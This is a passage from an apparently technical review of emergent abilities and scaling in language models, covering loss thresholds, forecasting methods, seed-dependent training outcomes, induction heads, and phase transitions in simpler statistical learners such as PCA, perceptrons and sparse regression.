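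Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present more systematic evidence against the smooth-trend view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 Transformers on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against each model's loss on that text. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

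A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. With the amount of training text fixed, suppose the loss follows E + (N₀/N)^a, where E is the part that no increase in size will remove and N₀ is a constant. The loss then reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀ · (η − E)^(−1/a).

Below that size the score stays at chance, even though the loss is falling smoothly the whole time.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but probably because models became less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at identifying the right one. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and no model beat that until its loss fell below about 2.2. The early improvement therefore probably doesn't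 support the smooth-trend view, and some of the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA could have the same explanation.

The evidence for the threshold is limited. Twenty-eight smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tests, so the rise appears only in versions of three other models saved during long training runs. Du and colleagues also did not rescore the maths problems, so exact-match scoring could still be causing the flat stretch there. On the exams, they found a bend followed by a gradual climb, which is less dramatic than GPT-3's addition curve.

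All of these models were Transformers. An n-gram model also assigns probabilities to text and so has a loss, but no one seems to have checked whether its exam scores would rise above chance at a similar loss, or whether its loss could get that low.

### Forecasting the jump from smaller models

If a harsh score hides smooth improvement in an ability, researchers should be able to use measurements on small models to forecast when the score will rise sharply. Schaeffer drew this conclusion about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities, in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023): "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Wei agreed that replacing exact match with a smooth metric would be very valuable if it allowed such forecasts, but had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth metric did.

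Early results supported Wei. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. Of the other 28, some improved abruptly, but others got worse with scale, rose and fell, or were too noisy to show a trend.

The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that shared much of its setup. In one study, the trend on a test of yes-or-no questions disappeared because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts of task scores as noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

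In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found one reason that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict from scale. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options change with scale.

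Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much scoring weakens the correlation between performance and training compute on a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. Once they compared the right option with the wrong ones, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring by accuracy lowered the correlations further. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so although it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, it did not make results easy to forecast.

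Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting accuracy directly from training compute, C. Their formula is

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. This is the same form as the exact-match formula, −ln(exact match) = L · (c/N)^a, with compute in place of parameters. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted the data, and they don't claim to know why it works.

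On 12 tests, Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by about 2 percentage points on average. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. But they left out models that scored within 5 points of chance when fitting the formula, and they report that forecasts become reliable only above some amount of compute, which varies from test to test. They can therefore predict how a rise will continue after it has started, but what matters for the dispute about emergence is the harder problem of predicting when it will start.

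Researchers need a different measurement to see progress before a model's first correct answers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still predict the solution's tokens well. From the first 80,000 steps of one training run, they forecast scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million with an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, their method had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests. They also forecast later performance of a single model during training, so the result doesn't show that the method would work from small models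 to large ones.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) forecast the performance of large models from small ones. They used a family of language models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. Models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations got at most about 2% of GSM8K problems right, so their scores showed almost no trend to extrapolate.

The researchers made the problems easier by adjustable amounts. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, or a solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence its choice of each token. With enough help, even small models scored well above zero. More help had much the same effect as more compute, which suggested a formula whose simplest version is

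accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))),

where C is here the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted constants. Small models with a lot of help reveal how quickly accuracy rises with compute. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for larger models without help.

With help from the stronger model, this method used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the unaided score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations barely improved it. Across several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

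This is the best evidence so far that a flat stretch can hide steady progress. The small models' unaided scores were nearly useless for forecasting, but their aided scores followed a trend regular enough to extend a thousandfold. The result also suggests Wei was partly right. The full version of the formula includes a floor, where the unaided score stays until a model is large enough, so the flat stretch and the later take-off are real features of the test people care about, though more predictable than they look.

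A continuous score is not necessarily a good measure of hidden ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to use loss on worked solutions to rank seven models that all scored near zero on a maths competition, and seven that did so on a very difficult general exam. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 means chance, the ranking by loss scored 0.33 on the competition and −0.05 on the exam. This doesn't contradict the derivation by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, because they compared models within one family, whereas these models came from different families.

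The hinted forecasts are also less accurate with fewer training runs. Using a single run at each size instead of an average over several raised the average error for the same model family from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem. The researchers already had the large models whose scores they were forecasting, so a firmer test would be to publish a forecast for an ability that no existing model has, and then train the larger model.

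## Abilities that some training runs learn and others do not

Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can end up with different abilities. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so most published scaling curves show a single run at each size. This matters little if all runs of a given size score about the same, but for some abilities, some runs learn the task and others don't. A curve made of single runs can then jump, even under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, while the average over many runs rises smoothly.

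### One run, the mean and the median

Suppose a model scores 100% on a task if its training run succeeds and 0% if it fails. The chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over five model sizes. The last two columns show what two researchers might see if each trained one model per size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean of many runs | Median of many runs | First researcher | Second researcher |
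|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mean across runs climbs steadily with model size, but the median jumps between the third and fourth sizes because the middle run fails until the chance of success passes 50%. A researcher with one run per size has a 59% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any size from the second to the fifth. In another 39% of cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

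The first researcher saw a real jump, since the fourth model can do the task and the third can't. But a quarter of models at the second size also learn the task, so the jump doesn't mark the size at which it becomes learnable. OpenAI published one run at each of GPT-3's eight sizes, so nobody knows whether a second 13-billion-parameter model would also have got 8% of three-digit sums right.

### Scores that form two clusters

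In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped at one size, while the mean score and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.

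The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer. On a second task, counting from one number to another, they could get either a sudden jump or an almost straight line by choosing different seeds.

One change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. In the smallest networks, no run could add the longer numbers, but a cluster of successful runs appeared as soon as the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Their results are therefore consistent with a true threshold in size, well below the size at which most runs succeed. But layers come in whole numbers, so it is impossible to test whether the change would be gradual between two layers and three.

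Results on the counting task may also explain why some scores fall before they rise, a pattern Wei had raised against the scoring-rule argument. As the networks got wider, average accuracy dipped and then recovered because the share of runs that succeeded fell temporarily. Average accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every run scored about 0%. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters, also trained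 with 10%, reliably scored roughly at the guessing level or higher. The two clusters differ mainly in whether the models answer in the required format, so they are weak evidence of differences in knowledge or reasoning.

Averaging over random seeds doesn't remove every jump. In a test of turning statements into questions, mean accuracy rose abruptly from near 0% to 80% when sentences that reveal the correct grammatical rule reached 10% of one part of the training data, although this test varied the mixture of data rather than scale.

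### Attention heads and induction heads

In Transformers, much of the evidence suggests that successful and failed runs differ in their attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head learns its own way of setting how much a token draws on itself and on earlier tokens.

The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Okafor" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This normally takes two attention heads in different layers. The first records at each token which token came before it, so the record at "Okafor" is "Mrs". The second finds the earlier token whose record matches the current token and copies that earlier token.

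*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads form during a short part of training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, although the overall loss showed only a small bump. The shift didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained some small models on different data.

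Olsson and colleagues tested whether the mechanism causes the ability by changing the attention calculation so that a single layer could form the whole mechanism. One-layer models then gained the ability, which they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between the mechanism and the ability.

A model's behaviour can change suddenly without any one attention head changing suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a sharp drop in loss as induction heads formed in small Transformers. But according to Barez and colleagues' summary of that paper, many heads developed gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp change.

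### Ten runs at each of five sizes

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected the two lines of work in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters).

One test gave the model a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, and checked whether the missing digit was the model's most likely next token. Only some runs learned this at the smaller sizes, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Successful runs learned the task at widely varying times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model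 and the next. These copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training. Because probability is a continuous score, the scoring rule didn't create these jumps.

The researchers then compared the first copy that succeeded with the copy just before it. They recorded the attention pattern of each head in the later copy and imposed it on the same head in the earlier copy, leaving everything else unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, then imposed the patterns of the top 16 together. The earlier copy then recovered most of the later copy's performance, so it already had nearly everything the task required except the right attention patterns.

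The same method worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. The method has a built-in advantage, though, because the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they tested. It is reassuring that when they checked several digit strings on the largest model, the top heads for different strings overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for heads picked at random.

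Scores on different prompts for the same task also jumped at different times, so a benchmark score averaged over hundreds of prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

These results also explain how a jump during training can become a jump with size. Models of all five sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the chance of success at each size is the chance that a model learns the task before training stops. If models of one size typically need 200,000 steps and models of the next size need 100,000, most runs of the first size will fail and most of the second will succeed.

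Ten seeds are too few to show whether that chance rises smoothly. If five of ten runs succeed, the true chance could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The word "randomly" may also overstate how much the runs differ. Barez and colleagues cite another study of repeated training runs, which found that, with a few exceptions, abilities appear at similar stages in most runs.

### Finding the right positions in a long input

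Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that have one. In the first, the model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The loss of a one-layer Transformer stayed flat for long stretches and then fell in steps. At each step, the model learned the rule for one output bit, and runs with different random seeds learned the rules in different orders.

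Gradual training struggles with this task because a model that has found two of the three relevant bits still predicts the answer no better than chance. Finding the third bit makes its predictions perfect. The data contain enough information to learn the rules, since the standard method for solving simultaneous equations could recover every one from a few dozen examples.

When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but finished learning in under 1,000 steps with it.

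The second task used rows of coloured cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 rules that the model has to infer from earlier rows. The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but with longer rows it stayed flat for longer and then dropped abruptly. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps unless it received the attention bonus. The rules and the kind of network were the same throughout, so the length of the input alone could turn gradual learning into abrupt learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theoretical result for a simplified Transformer, in which the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length.

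More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern. More layers helped on the coloured-cell task but hurt on the bit task, where networks with eight or twelve layers had learned nothing useful after 10,000 steps. Parameter count alone would therefore be a poor guide to when the ability appears.

MLP-Mixer, another kind of network, learned the bit task about ten times faster than the Transformer. It has no attention heads and combines positions using weights that stay the same for every input, whereas the Transformer has to compute its attention afresh for each input. But MLP-Mixer did worse with the coloured cells, probably because it had to learn the three-cell pattern separately at every position. Several other designs did worse than the Transformer on both tasks. The difficulty behind these jumps therefore depends on the particular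 combination of network and task, and is not common to neural networks in general.

### How many jumps add up to a smooth curve

If models learn individual skills suddenly, their overall loss could still fall smoothly, as in the earlier example of a thousand tasks with separate thresholds. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned that idea into a theory that predicts the shape of the curve. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a skill or not. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. The kth skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to

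k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is useful, the avoidable loss that remains after n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills not yet learned:

Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

With α = 1, for example, a model that has learned ten skills has about 5.8% of its original avoidable loss left, and one that has learned a hundred has 0.6%. The eleventh skill removes only 0.5% of the original amount, too little to notice on the overall curve. If each skill needs the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(−α), which is a scaling law. If each skill instead needs a fixed number of training examples, the loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)).

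The researchers tested this on 500 small tasks that resemble the bit task above. In each, the network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1, and extra input bits indicated which task to do. Some tasks appeared far more often than others. As the networks or their training sets grew, the networks learned more tasks, each fairly suddenly, and the average loss followed a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 tasks. The drop in average loss took about 23 times as long as the drop on a typical task. When two tasks shared a component, the loss could also fall in two steps, one for each part of the solution.

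The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured Pythia models' loss on about 10 million tokens of text. Loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but more often it fell at several. That fits the theory if most predictions draw on many skills, but it also fits ordinary gradual improvement. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They had only one run at each size and acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of parameter count well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

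The derivation does not require a neural network. Michaud and colleagues credit Marcus Hutter with an earlier model in which a learner knows a feature once that feature has appeared in training. The nearest-neighbour symbol reader from the previous section works this way. If the symbol frequencies followed a power law, the symbol reader's average error would fall along a power law too.

### Why learning one skill can be sudden

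The theory assumes that each skill arrives suddenly but doesn't explain why. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using a model simple enough to solve on paper. The model starts with the correct rule for every task and only has to learn how strongly to apply each one. Each strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, a and b.

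Training changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. While both are tiny, neither changes much. As one grows it speeds up the other, until the strength approaches its target and growth slows again. If r is the strength as a share of its target and r₀ is its starting value, then after training time T

r = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) · exp(−c · p · T)),

where p is the task's frequency and c is a constant. This is an S-shaped curve. Starting from 0.01% of the target, the model spends 61% of the time it needs to reach 90% just getting to 10%. If a single number set the strength instead, growth would be fastest at the start, and the model would reach 10% in about 5% of that time. In both versions, a task that appears half as often takes twice as long.

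Nam and colleagues adjusted the model to match a two-layer neural network on one task, then used it to predict when such a network would learn each of five tasks. The predictions were close for training time, amount of data and network width, but the real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each task, and its jumps with increasing data were steeper. Results varied most when the researchers changed the width, probably because some runs used their few hidden units on rare tasks before common ones.

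The S-shape comes from multiplying two learned numbers, which some models other than neural networks also do. Matrix factorisation, for instance, approximates a large table, such as people's ratings of films, by the product of two smaller tables. Training it gradually from small starting values produces the same slow start and rapid rise.

### The same split in clustering and matrix factorisation

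Runs can split into successes and failures only if training involves randomness and can end at more than one solution. Standard linear regression and kernel machines normally have a single best solution, which a correct procedure finds from any starting point, so runs on the same data give the same result. Tree ensembles use randomness, but averaging hundreds of trees removes most of the difference between runs.

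K-means clustering has both ingredients but doesn't use a neural network. It sorts data points into groups, starting with a chosen number of centres placed among them at random. It then assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The result can depend heavily on where the centres started.

Fritzke (2020), in *Breathing K-Means*, ran an improved version of k-means 10,000 times on points that formed 25 separate clusters. With 50 centres, the best arrangement puts two in each cluster, and only 12 runs reached it. Another 568 runs left one cluster a centre short and had about 3% more error. About 3,940 left two clusters short (about 6% more error), and 4,820 left three short (about 8%). Error is continuous, but the results still fell into distinct groups, much as the addition scores did.

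The chance of success can also rise gradually with scale. *Spherical Double K-Means* (2025) tested a relative of k-means, designed for text, that keeps the best result from several random starts, so more starts use more training compute. In 100 trials at each setting, the method found the best solution 29% of the time with one start, 77% with five, 91% with ten and every time with twenty.

A similar calculation works for the number of parameters, because each centre in k-means is a set of adjustable numbers. *Clustering Stability* (2010) explains that if the clusters are far apart and each one starts with at least one centre, the centres tend to stay in their clusters. Suppose there are ten equally large clusters and the starting centres are random data points. The chance that every cluster gets at least one centre is 5% with 15 centres, 21% with 20, 63% with 30 and 86% with 40. The chance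 of success is somewhat higher, because a run can sometimes recover from a missed cluster. A researcher who ran k-means once at each of these sizes could easily see it fail with 15 and 20 centres and succeed with 30 and 40.

*Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models* (2019) comes closest to repeating the Transformer experiments with other models. Buhai, Halpern and colleagues generated data from eight hidden causes, each of which made certain features likely to appear. They fitted models with room for 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 causes, using 500 random starts for each size. On every data set, the larger models recovered all eight causes in more runs than the smallest model did, although the benefit eventually levelled off or slightly reversed.

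These models of hidden causes aren't neural networks, but the main fitting procedure used a small one. The researchers found the same benefit without a neural network in sparse coding, a type of matrix factorisation. The matches between learned and true causes kept changing until late in training, so extra causes did more than add chances of a lucky start. Something similar may be true of extra attention heads, in which case it would be too simple to treat them as separate searches.

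Methods other than neural networks can therefore also succeed suddenly in one run while the average across runs improves smoothly. But clustering and matrix factorisation don't face the obstacle that Baherwani and colleagues identified, which is learning which few positions in a long input to attend to. They kept those positions fixed in their artificial tasks, and they note that attention patterns that depend on the content of the input, such as induction heads, may behave differently. Learning a useful attention pattern can also have much wider effects than finding a cluster. An induction head helps with almost any text that repeats itself, while finding a missing cluster improves a k-means run's description of one data set. The Pythia experiments cover only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they don't establish that attention patterns also caused the jumps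 in arithmetic or exam scores reported for much larger models.

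## Amounts of data below which nothing can be learned

In the bit task from the previous section, a few dozen examples contained enough information to work out the rules, but gradual training had difficulty finding the rules. Examples can also contain too little information to separate the pattern from the noise, in which case even a learner with unlimited computing power fails. For some problems, this shortage ends at a definite amount of data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews theory that locates such points, much of it for methods far simpler than a neural network.

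### Finding one direction in noisy data

Principal component analysis (PCA) treats each example as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and finds the direction in which the points vary most. Scientists have used it for more than a century, and its uses include finding groups of genes that work together. It has no hidden layers, and standard linear algebra gives its answer directly.

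To study when PCA works, statisticians hide one direction in noise. In the version that *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents, each example is

x = g + √θ · z · u,

where g is noise with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, u is the hidden direction, and z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance is therefore 1 + θ along u and 1 in every direction at right angles to it.

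The squared overlap between PCA's answer and u is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles, which is roughly what a random guess achieves in many dimensions. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, proved a formula for it when d and the number of examples n both grow without limit in a fixed ratio. The squared overlap is zero if n is below d/θ². Above that,

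squared overlap = (nθ²/d − 1) / (nθ²/d + θ).

The survey *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. With 1,000 dimensions and θ = 0.5, the threshold is 4,000 examples.

| Examples | Largest variance that noise produces | Variance that the hidden direction produces | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.00 | hidden in the noise | 0 |
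| 4,000 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2.09 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 8,000 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 0.86 |

The middle columns show why there is a threshold. A space with 1,000 dimensions has so many directions that noise will spread the points unusually far along some of them. The largest variance that noise produces is (1 + √(d/n))², which shrinks as examples accumulate. Above 4,000 examples, the hidden direction produces a larger variance, (1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)), so PCA can pick it out. Below 4,000, the hidden direction doesn't stand out, and PCA returns a direction that reflects only noise.

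Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, and some physicists call it retarded learning. It is a strict phase transition of the continuous kind, because the slope of the overlap changes abruptly but the overlap doesn't jump. It is a weaker example of a threshold change, because PCA needs twice the threshold amount of data to reach a squared overlap of 0.40 and ten times the threshold amount to reach 0.86.

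With finite data, the chance of success rises with the number of examples, and no exact number separates success from failure. The result on a single data set can still change suddenly. In one of Nadler's simulations, with 200 dimensions and 50 examples, the overlap with the true direction fell smoothly as the noise increased, then dropped sharply at a noise level of about 1.85, when a direction made of noise overtook the true one. The formula for infinite size gives a threshold of 1.98.

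### Whether a better method could do it with less data

Whether a better method could avoid PCA's threshold depends on what the learner knows about the hidden direction beforehand. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) showed this by investigating when any statistical test could reliably distinguish data with a hidden direction from pure noise.

If the direction u is equally likely to point anywhere, or if its entries have equal size and random signs, no test can reliably detect it below PCA's threshold. Estimating u is also impossible in both cases, so a neural network with the same data would fail too. These proofs apply in the limit of infinite size. They rule out only reliable tests, and some tests do slightly better than guessing below the threshold.

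If u has only a few non-zero entries, the threshold may apply to PCA but not to other methods. One alternative keeps only the measurements with the largest variance and then runs PCA on those. According to *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013), this works in a restricted version of the problem with a number of examples proportional to s² log d, where s is the number of non-zero entries. Going from a thousand dimensions to a million doubles that number but multiplies PCA's threshold by a thousand.

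Computing time can impose a separate limit. *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* also cites a result that no reasonably fast method can solve the sparse problem once s exceeds roughly √n, assuming a well-known conjecture in computer science is true.

Researchers often separate these cases by calculating how well a Bayes-optimal learner would do. This ideal learner has unlimited computing time and is given the process that generated the data, but not the particular hidden answer. It starts with a probability for every possible answer, updates those probabilities with each example, and makes the prediction with the lowest expected error. No other learner can have a lower average error, so a threshold for the Bayes-optimal learner comes from the problem and applies to every model class. If the Bayes-optimal learner improves smoothly where some method jumps, the jump comes from the method.

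### A perceptron that jumps to perfect accuracy

PCA's overlap climbs from zero, but the perceptron, which counts as a linear model here, can jump from many mistakes to none when each of its weights must be +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs yes or no, and a "student" tries to find weights that reproduce the labels. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) puts the threshold at about 1.245 examples per weight. Exponentially many students fit all the examples below that threshold, but typically only the teacher's weights do above it.

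A counting argument shows why the student's accuracy jumps. Two perceptrons whose weights have overlap R (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) disagree on a share arccos(R)/π of random inputs, so a small difference in weights causes a surprisingly large difference in answers. Take 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples:

- A student that differs from the teacher in 10 weights disagrees on 6.4% of inputs. Its chance of fitting every example is 0.936^1000, or about 10^−29. There are about 10^23 such students, so probably none of them fits.
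- A student that differs in 150 weights disagrees on 25% of inputs, and its chance of fitting every example is about 10^−127. But there are about 10^182 such students, so on average about 10^55 of them fit.

The data therefore eliminate the nearly correct students first and leave vast numbers of poor ones. The learner can't approach the teacher gradually, because no students close to the teacher remain. With 1,500 examples, the average number of students with 150 differences from the teacher that still fit falls to about 10^−8. Across all distances, the chance that any wrong student fits is well under one in a hundred thousand.

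This simple count guarantees perfect accuracy once there are about 1.45 examples per weight. It overestimates the true threshold because a few unusual data sets, each fit by an enormous number of wrong students, inflate the average. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes, in physics terms, a similar competition between the student's errors and the number of students at each distance from the teacher.

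Physicists first calculated the threshold with the replica method, which isn't rigorous. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the physicists' formula is correct in the limit of infinitely many weights and examples. They computed a threshold of 1.249 numerically from the formula, without proving a bound on the error.

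The jump disappears if the teacher's weights can vary continuously. Barbier and colleagues also considered a teacher with some weights at zero and the rest drawn from a bell curve. The ideal learner's error then falls smoothly with more data, and logistic regression, a common linear classifier, has an error very close to the ideal learner's. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) reports a similar contrast with more than two possible labels, where ±1 weights produce a jump. All these cases use the same perceptron design, so a learner's model class isn't enough to predict whether its error will jump.

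A learner can't reach 1.249 in practice by checking every student, because there are 2^1000 of them. The best efficient method that Barbier and colleagues know is approximate message passing, which repeatedly refines an estimate of every weight and of its uncertainty. It becomes perfect only above 1.493 examples per weight. Between the two values the data determine the answer, but no known efficient method finds it, and the researchers suspect that none exists. This gap also depends on the problem. When the weights vary continuously, message passing matches the ideal learner at every amount of data.

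The transition is even starker when the teacher's answer depends on whether its weighted sum is far from zero in either direction. The cut-off is set so that both answers are equally common. The ideal learner does no better than guessing until it has one example per weight, and is perfect beyond that. No learner could be perfect with fewer examples, because N weights of ±1 contain N bits of information and a yes-or-no label provides at most one. Message passing needs 1.566 examples per weight. Barbier and colleagues also trained a neural network with two hidden layers, which learned the rule only approximately and needed far more data.

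### All or nothing in linear regression

Linear regression can have the same kind of jump. Suppose that only k of p measurements affect an outcome, each with a weight of 1, and that the learner has to find out which. Each outcome is the sum of the k relevant measurements plus noise of variance σ². Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that there is a critical number of examples,

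n* = 2k · log(p/k) / log(1 + k/σ²).

In the limit of infinitely many measurements, with few of them relevant and little noise, a learner with slightly fewer than n* examples can't identify even a small fixed fraction of the relevant measurements, but one with slightly more can identify almost all of them. With a million measurements, 100 of them relevant, and noise of variance 1, n* is about 400.

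Information theory explains both the number and the suddenness. Choosing k measurements out of p requires about k · log(p/k) units of information, and one example provides at most ½ · log(1 + k/σ²). Dividing the first by the second gives n*. More precisely, the information from the next example is at most

½ · log(1 + E/σ²),

where E is the learner's remaining squared error about the weights. E starts at about k and falls as the learner identifies relevant measurements, so an example provides the full amount only while the learner has identified almost nothing. If n* examples are just enough to find the answer, each of them must have provided the full amount. The learner must therefore have known almost nothing until the end.

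Below the threshold, the learner gathers information throughout but still can't name a single relevant measurement, because the information goes into ruling out combinations. There are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 measurements from a million. Halfway to the threshold, very roughly 10^221 of them are still plausible, and a typical one shares hardly any measurements with the right answer. This resembles the perceptron, where the students that remain are far from the teacher.

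The theorem describes a limit that real data sets don't come close to. The explicit conditions in the proof cover the "nothing" half only if p/k exceeds about 10^165. The "all" half is more practical. In the example above, it guarantees that a learner with about 920 examples will get no more than about a tenth of the relevant measurements wrong at least 86% of the time. The proof requires these sizes, but the actual change may be fairly abrupt in much smaller problems.

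Reeves and colleagues' learner checks every possible combination, which is infeasible when there are 10^442 of them, and they know of no efficient method that succeeds close to n*. A known guarantee for the lasso, a popular form of linear regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, requires about 2k · log(p − k) examples. Here that is 2,760, almost seven times n*.

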